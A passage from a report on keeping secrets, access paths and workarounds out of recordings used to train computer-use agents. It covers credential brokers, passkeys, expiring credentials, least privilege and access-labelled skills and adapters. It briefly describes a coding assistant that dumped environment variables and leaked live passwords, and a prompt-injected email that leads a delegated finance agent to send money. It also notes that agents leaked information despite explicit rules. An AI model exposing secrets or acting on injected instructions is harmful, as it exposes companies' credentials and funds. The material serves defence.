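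The schedule has to cover copies made during cleaning, such as extracted frames, OCR text and previews in the reviewers' software. ProAgentBench's documentation notes that some participants' folders include files from the privacy process, which may contain copies of screenshots. If a copy was made before redaction, releasing it would expose the information that was removed.

Deleting the originals does not prevent later checks. The company can scan the cleaned recordings again when better detectors appear.

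### A checklist for releasing a dataset

1. **Revoke every secret found.** Do this first, and include secrets from rejected recordings. Someone may already have copied the files, and redaction can't change that. Check the relevant access logs for signs that anyone has used the secret.
2. **Search all channels again.** Look for each known secret in its original, partial and encoded forms.
3. **Test the cleaning process.** Plant fake secrets in some recordings before cleaning and confirm that none survive. Developers who will train on the data can also plant canaries or use differential privacy, but neither replaces redaction.
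4. **Have a new reviewer check a random sample.** If 300 recordings contain no leaks, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the recordings do, assuming the reviewer would notice a leak.
5. **Get approval from someone who knows the security policy.** That person should check the workarounds and access paths, including any that the software replaced with placeholders.
6. **Inspect the exact files that will be released.** Look for hidden folders, thumbnails, databases and file names that contain usernames or server addresses.
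7. **Release no more than each user needs.** ProAgentBench restricts raw screenshots to approved researchers. GUIGuard-Bench withholds about half of its real recordings and runs tests on them for outside developers, who receive only the overall scores.
8. **Delete the originals, temporary copies and list of secrets.** Record who deleted them and when, and check that the backups will expire.
9. **Plan for a leak after release.** Name someone who can revoke a secret the same day, and give the people in the recordings a way to withdraw them. The company can remove a recording from future versions, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

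## Which access controls limit what an observing agent can learn and use?

Cleaning recordings can miss a secret, so a company also needs controls that still work when a recording contains something it shouldn't. Some controls keep secrets away from the recorder or make them expire quickly. Others restrict what the agent can do with its knowledge, who can use the skills it learns, and which computers may run a recorder.

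### One login through a credential broker

A credential broker is a service that uses or injects a secret on an agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. It can also fill in an administrator's password while she records a demonstration, so the keystroke log doesn't capture it.

1Password for Claude, which MacRumors (2026) covered in July, lets Claude sign in to websites with logins from the user's password manager. According to 1Password and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, a login works like this:

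1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for a login.
2. 1Password shows the user which saved login Claude wants. The user approves it, chooses another or refuses, and confirms with a biometric check such as a fingerprint.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the username, password and any one-time code.
4. 1Password checks that the page doesn't expose the password or code. If the login failed, it clears the fields.
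5. Claude starts reading the page again. It knows which login it used, but not the password or code.

Each approval covers only the logins the user selected and lasts until that agent session ends. The secret values don't pass through 1Password's or Anthropic's servers.

Claude stops reading the page in step 3, but a separate recorder may keep running. A recorder that captures page source could copy the password from the field before the browser submits it. A company that records these sessions should pause every recorder during the login.

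The product also doesn't cover everything an administrator needs. It runs only on Macs, and it fills only website logins, so it can't enter a password at a sudo prompt in a terminal. It doesn't support passkeys, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work.

### Brokers for command-line tools

Agents that use command-line tools often need API keys. The instructions for many agent frameworks call for storing these keys unencrypted in environment variables, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Environment variables are named values that a program can read while it runs, and an agent can easily print them all. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords.

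Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a broker that would make this mistake less harmful. The environment variable holds only a placeholder, and the real key stays in a vault. The service attaches the key to requests for approved domains as they leave the agent's sandbox. If the agent printed its environment variables, it would reveal only the placeholder. This works for most tools that send their key in a web request, but many databases use other protocols.

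*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar broker at a healthcare company, where an audit had found keys in shell settings, project folders and configuration files that any user could read.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's broker. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding the token. The researchers then searched for the token in environment variables, 12 common storage locations, and the responses from three websites that return whatever they receive, but never found it. All 16 checks gave the secure result, but a test this small can't show how often a broker would fail in practice.

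One connection in the test failed. The broker put the key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address and rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but a company could have the same problem with an old internal system, and its administrators might go back to typing the password.

A broker also doesn't limit what a key can do. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgment to score several threats before and after adding their broker, on a scale up to 25. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

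A broker also can't protect secrets it doesn't supply. If an agent opens a configuration file that contains another key, or a server prints a password in an error message, the secret enters the agent's context and possibly its logs.

Brokers keep many secrets in one place, which makes them attractive targets. In 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored and advised them to replace their credentials. In November 2026, MacRumors reported a security breach at 1Password.

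### Why a recorded passkey login can't be replayed

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys for one website. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user, often in secure hardware. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, the user confirms, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that the browser supplies the website's address for the signature, so a fake login page can't obtain a signature that works on the real site.

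A recorder could capture every pixel, key press and network message in this exchange without giving an attacker a way to log in later, because the next login uses a new challenge and the old signature won't work. Authsignal, which sells authentication software, gives the same explanation in its summary of a 2024 NIST supplement that newer NIST guidelines have replaced. If the administrator unlocks her passkey with a PIN, the key log may contain the PIN, but a thief would normally still need her device.

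The protection covers only the login, so a recorder with access to page source or network traffic could still copy the session token afterwards. Some services can tie the token to a private key on the user's device, so a copy doesn't work on another device.

Passkeys require a person to confirm each login, so agents can't use them for unattended overnight jobs. Older internal systems may not accept passkeys.

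Ganesan proposes giving each agent its own keys, held in secure hardware that the model can't reach. A named person would use their passkey to sign a mandate listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and an expiry date. Routine actions would need no further approval, but risky ones would. For services that don't support this scheme, a broker would obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so there are no results on how well it works.

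### An eight-hour certificate and a permanent key

Another approach is to make secrets expire, assuming that a recorder will capture some of them. Suppose an administrator connects to servers with a temporary key and a certificate valid from 9:00 to 17:00, while her colleague uses a permanent key. Both accidentally open their private keys on screen at 10:00 while recording.

| When an attacker gets the key | Temporary key with eight-hour certificate | Permanent key |
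|---|---|---|
| 11:00 the same day, from the stolen recording | Works for six more hours | Works |
| 9:00 the next day, from a skill file | Expired | Works |
| Six weeks later, from a model trained on the recording | Expired | Works until someone revokes it |

Credential expiry is a strong defence against extraction from a model, but it protects much less against someone who can watch the recording as it arrives. A short-lived credential in an agent's memory can still be reused until it expires, according to agentgateway (2026), which makes software that controls agents' network traffic.

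A draft internet standard posted with the IETF is meant to reduce this remaining risk. Its broker gives agents short-lived credentials with narrow permissions and ties each credential to the agent that received it, so a thief can't simply copy it to another machine and use it there.

Permanent credentials are still common in agent software. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a system that can issue expiring tokens.

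When a system accepts only passwords, the company can get some of the same benefit by changing the password after each recorded session. This is easier with a broker. In Anthropic's service, for example, an administrator updates the key in the vault, and running agents use the new one on their next request.

Expiring credentials need a reliable service to issue them. If that service goes down, administrators may need an emergency account with a long-lived password, and a recording of that password would be especially dangerous. The company should change the password as soon as the outage ends.

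Certificate expiry does not erase the access paths or workarounds an agent has learned. For example, an agent that has learned to silence an alert can do so just as easily with a new certificate.

### The confused deputy problem

Replacing every secret won't help if an agent has more authority than the person using it. A payroll clerk's agent, for example, could still become a confused deputy, using its own rights to do things for her that she isn't allowed to do.

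The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the example, the compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected system folder, which also held the billing file. A user who had no permission to change the billing file asked the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

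The general definition involves a user, a deputy and a privilege *p*, such as the right to open a server:

- *p* is not among the user's rights.
- *p* is among the deputy's rights.
- The user sends the deputy a request.
- The deputy uses *p* as a result.

The definition doesn't require bad intent. The clerk may only want her colleagues to be paid on time.

AI agents make the problem harder to control because their decisions can change with the wording of a prompt, whereas a compiler follows fixed rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that authority may be spread across several people, agents and services, and that hostile requests can arrive through prompt injection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that language models are also generally not trained to check whether a user has the authority to give an instruction.

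### Giving the agent limited rights of its own

A company should give the agent its own account instead of letting it borrow an administrator's. The account should follow least privilege, which means that it has only the access its tasks require. When the agent works for someone, the server should allow only actions that both of them may take:

allowed actions = agent's rights ∩ user's rights

Suppose the agent may view the payroll export's status, restart the export and silence its alert, while the clerk may view the status and restart the export. The server allows only actions permitted to both, so it refuses if the agent tries to silence the alert as the administrator did in her recording.

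*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the same principle to an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can read the personnel database for its administrative work, but it should answer this request using the employee's permissions.

The server has to check permissions on every request, including requests from inside the company's network. An agent that has learned a jump host's address then still can't get through without permission. The check fails on an old admin page that lets in anyone who knows its address. It also fails where users share one account, because the server can't distinguish a clerk from an administrator. The company can put such systems behind a gateway that identifies each user.

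These checks stop a workaround only if the permissions match the policy. The administrator's account can silence the alert, so the server would let the agent do it for her even if she hadn't filed a change request. The company could require a second person to approve that action each time, although people who see too many approval prompts may stop reading them.

Agents that delegate work need further checks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One email contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the rule that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and sends the money.

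When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent should never have more authority for the task than the first. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that a system should be able to trace the authority at every step back to a person who granted it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a monitor outside the model to check each upload, email, memory entry and new delegation before it takes effect. The monitor also tracks where the data came from and which agent now holds it, which checking the credential alone would not reveal.

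The main drawback is the work of defining permissions precisely. Giving an agent a general command line is quick, but as Chen and colleagues note, shell commands usually carry more direct authority than individual clicks. A command that only restarts the payroll export is much safer, but someone has to build and maintain it.

An outage may also disable the service that checks permissions. If that happens, the agent should stop and call a person, because allowing every request would remove the limits on its access while systems are already failing.

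### Skills that only cleared users can load

Server checks limit an agent's actions, but the agent may still reveal information it learned from recordings. A company can reduce this risk by labelling each recording according to who may see it, and giving any skill made from several recordings the most restrictive of their labels.

Suppose a payroll team and a network team share a helpdesk agent. The company uses the label Staff for recordings that any employee may see, Payroll for the payroll administrators' recordings, and Network for the network administrators' recordings. Payroll and Network both rank above Staff, but neither ranks above the other, so a skill that draws on both kinds of recordings needs both labels.

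| Skill | Labels on its recordings | Label on the skill | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a forgotten password | Staff | Staff | Every employee |
| Restart the payroll export | Staff and Payroll | Payroll | Payroll administrators |
| Change a firewall rule | Network | Network | Network administrators |
| Restore payroll after a network failure | Payroll and Network | Payroll and Network | People cleared for both |

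If a network administrator asks which server runs the payroll export, the software that runs the agent checks her clearance and doesn't load the payroll skill, so the model has no address to reveal. This is much safer than loading the skill and telling the model to keep the address private, because the agents in AgentCIBench still leaked information when they had explicit rules.

The agent's memory needs the same labels. If the agent loads the payroll skill and writes a note about the repair, the note should also carry the Payroll label. Otherwise, the agent could use that note to answer the network administrator's question.

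The last skill in the table may be useless if nobody belongs to both teams. The company could split the skill so each team does its own part, or have a reviewer remove the restricted details and lower the label. This problem will be common because a few seconds of a restricted page in one recording raises the label on the whole skill.

Access labels don't protect a token in a skill from people who are cleared to load that skill, and they don't stop a team from using its own workarounds. They also fail if someone gives a recording the wrong label or pastes a skill's text into a group chat.

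### Adapters for different clearances

Labels are harder to apply to a trained model because its weights mix what it learned from every recording. One solution is to train a separate adapter for each team. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. A common type, LoRA, adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to the original weights W₀:

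W = W₀ + BA

The payroll recordings affect only the payroll adapter. If the company later finds a password in them, it can delete that adapter and train a new one without retraining the whole model.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tested access control using separate adapters for different groups of data. They used two models and five text datasets, each divided into groups with different access rights. Software outside the model identified the user and activated the permitted adapter. On a set of factual questions divided into ten groups, exact-answer accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points between the correct adapter and an adapter for another group. An auditor could tell almost perfectly which adapter was active. Controlling access through the prompt alone didn't work in their tests.

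Users who belong to several groups are harder to serve. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three methods for users with access to two groups, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same factual questions for each method.

| Method | Accuracy gap between permitted and other adapters |
|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average their effects | 20 points |
| Merge the two adapters into one | 18 points |
| Train a new adapter on both groups' data | 59 points |

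A larger gap is better because it means cleared users benefit more from the restricted data than other people do. Training a new adapter worked best, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from three for two teams (each team alone, and both together) to 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, for ten teams. The researchers expect real organisations to need far fewer.

Adapter selection can also depend on a key. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) trained one adapter on original text and another on a version with personal details masked. The system activates the first adapter if the prompt starts with a valid key and the second if the key is missing or wrong. It selected the correct adapter every time in the tests.

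To measure leakage, the researchers removed a name from a court document and had an attacker use the model to pick it from 50 candidates. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. With Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 52.6% of the time with a valid key and 7.5% without one. The result without a key is above chance, so either some information leaked or the surrounding text helped identify the name.

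A stolen key works until the company revokes it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also don't try to stop authorised users from misusing the system, so an administrator who is allowed to activate the payroll adapter can still ask it for a colleague's password.

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, took a different approach that could suit a shared helpdesk agent. Their method trains two models on documents with different access levels and combines their predictions so that the lower probability dominates. One way to do this is the harmonic mean:

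combined score = 2ab / (a + b)

Here, *a* and *b* are the probabilities the two models assign to the same next word. Suppose the payroll model assigns a server name a probability of 0.9, while the network model assigns it 0.001. The combined score is about 0.002, so the agent is unlikely to produce the name. If both models assign a common step a probability of 0.9, its score remains 0.9. The agent could keep procedures that both teams use and withhold details that only one team knows. But the payroll team would need another source for its own server names.

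These experiments used text, and none tested a computer-use agent trained on recordings of administrators. Labelled skill files are probably a better starting point than adapters for most companies, because people can read, correct and withhold a file more easily.

### Deciding where recording is allowed

Privileged workstations are computers reserved for administrative work. Banning recorders on them is the simplest way to keep secrets, access paths and workarounds out of recordings, because a recorder can't capture activity on a machine where it can't run. There appears to be no published test of how well such bans work for agent training.

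The ban on recording has to cover connections from other computers too. If an administrator connects to her privileged workstation from an ordinary laptop, a recorder on the laptop can capture the whole session. The company may also have terminal logs from its audits, so it needs a rule against using them for training without approval.

Where recording is allowed, it should be off until someone approves it. Existing products apply this rule to whole features. For example, an administrator must allow Computer History before employees in a company workspace can opt in. Anthropic keeps 1Password for Claude off for organisations until an account owner enables it.

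Recordings of administrators need more specific approval. Each request should list the task, the systems involved, the people who may open the recording and the date the company will delete it. The approver should understand those systems and should not be the developer who wants the training data.

The company should also log every time someone opens, copies or exports a recording. To make later changes to the log detectable, each entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

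hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)

Ganesan proposes a log of agents' actions in which each entry uses the hash of the previous one, with copies of the latest hash stored elsewhere. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Someone who controls the server could still stop the logging, but would leave a visible gap.

An access log identifies possible thieves only after they have opened the recordings. It works best when few people have access and each gives a reason for opening a recording.

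These rules make it harder to collect demonstrations of rare repairs. They are also easy to ignore in an emergency, when nobody wants to wait for approval. The safest default is to leave the recorder off during an outage and re-enact the repair later on a staged system.

### What each control stops

| Control | Secrets | Access paths | Workarounds | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
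| Credential broker | Stops those it supplies | No | No | Connecting each system to the broker | Unsupported legacy systems; secrets printed in output |
| Passkeys | Leaves no reusable login secret | No | No | A person must confirm each login | Legacy systems; copied session tokens |
| Expiring credentials | Limits how long they work | No | No | Running a reliable issuing service | Same-day theft; permanent emergency passwords |
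| Limited agent account and server checks | Limits what a misused credential can do | Stops use, but not disclosure | Only if permissions match policy | Defining and maintaining permissions | Shared accounts; outages of the permission service |
| Labelled skills and adapters | Hides them from uncleared users | Hides them from uncleared users | Only for uncleared users | Labelling, and training extra adapters | Wrong labels; authorised insiders; stolen keys |
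| Recording rules | Keeps them out where recording is banned | Keeps them out where recording is banned | Keeps them out where recording is banned | Fewer demonstrations of rare tasks | Remote sessions; existing audit logs; rules ignored in emergencies |
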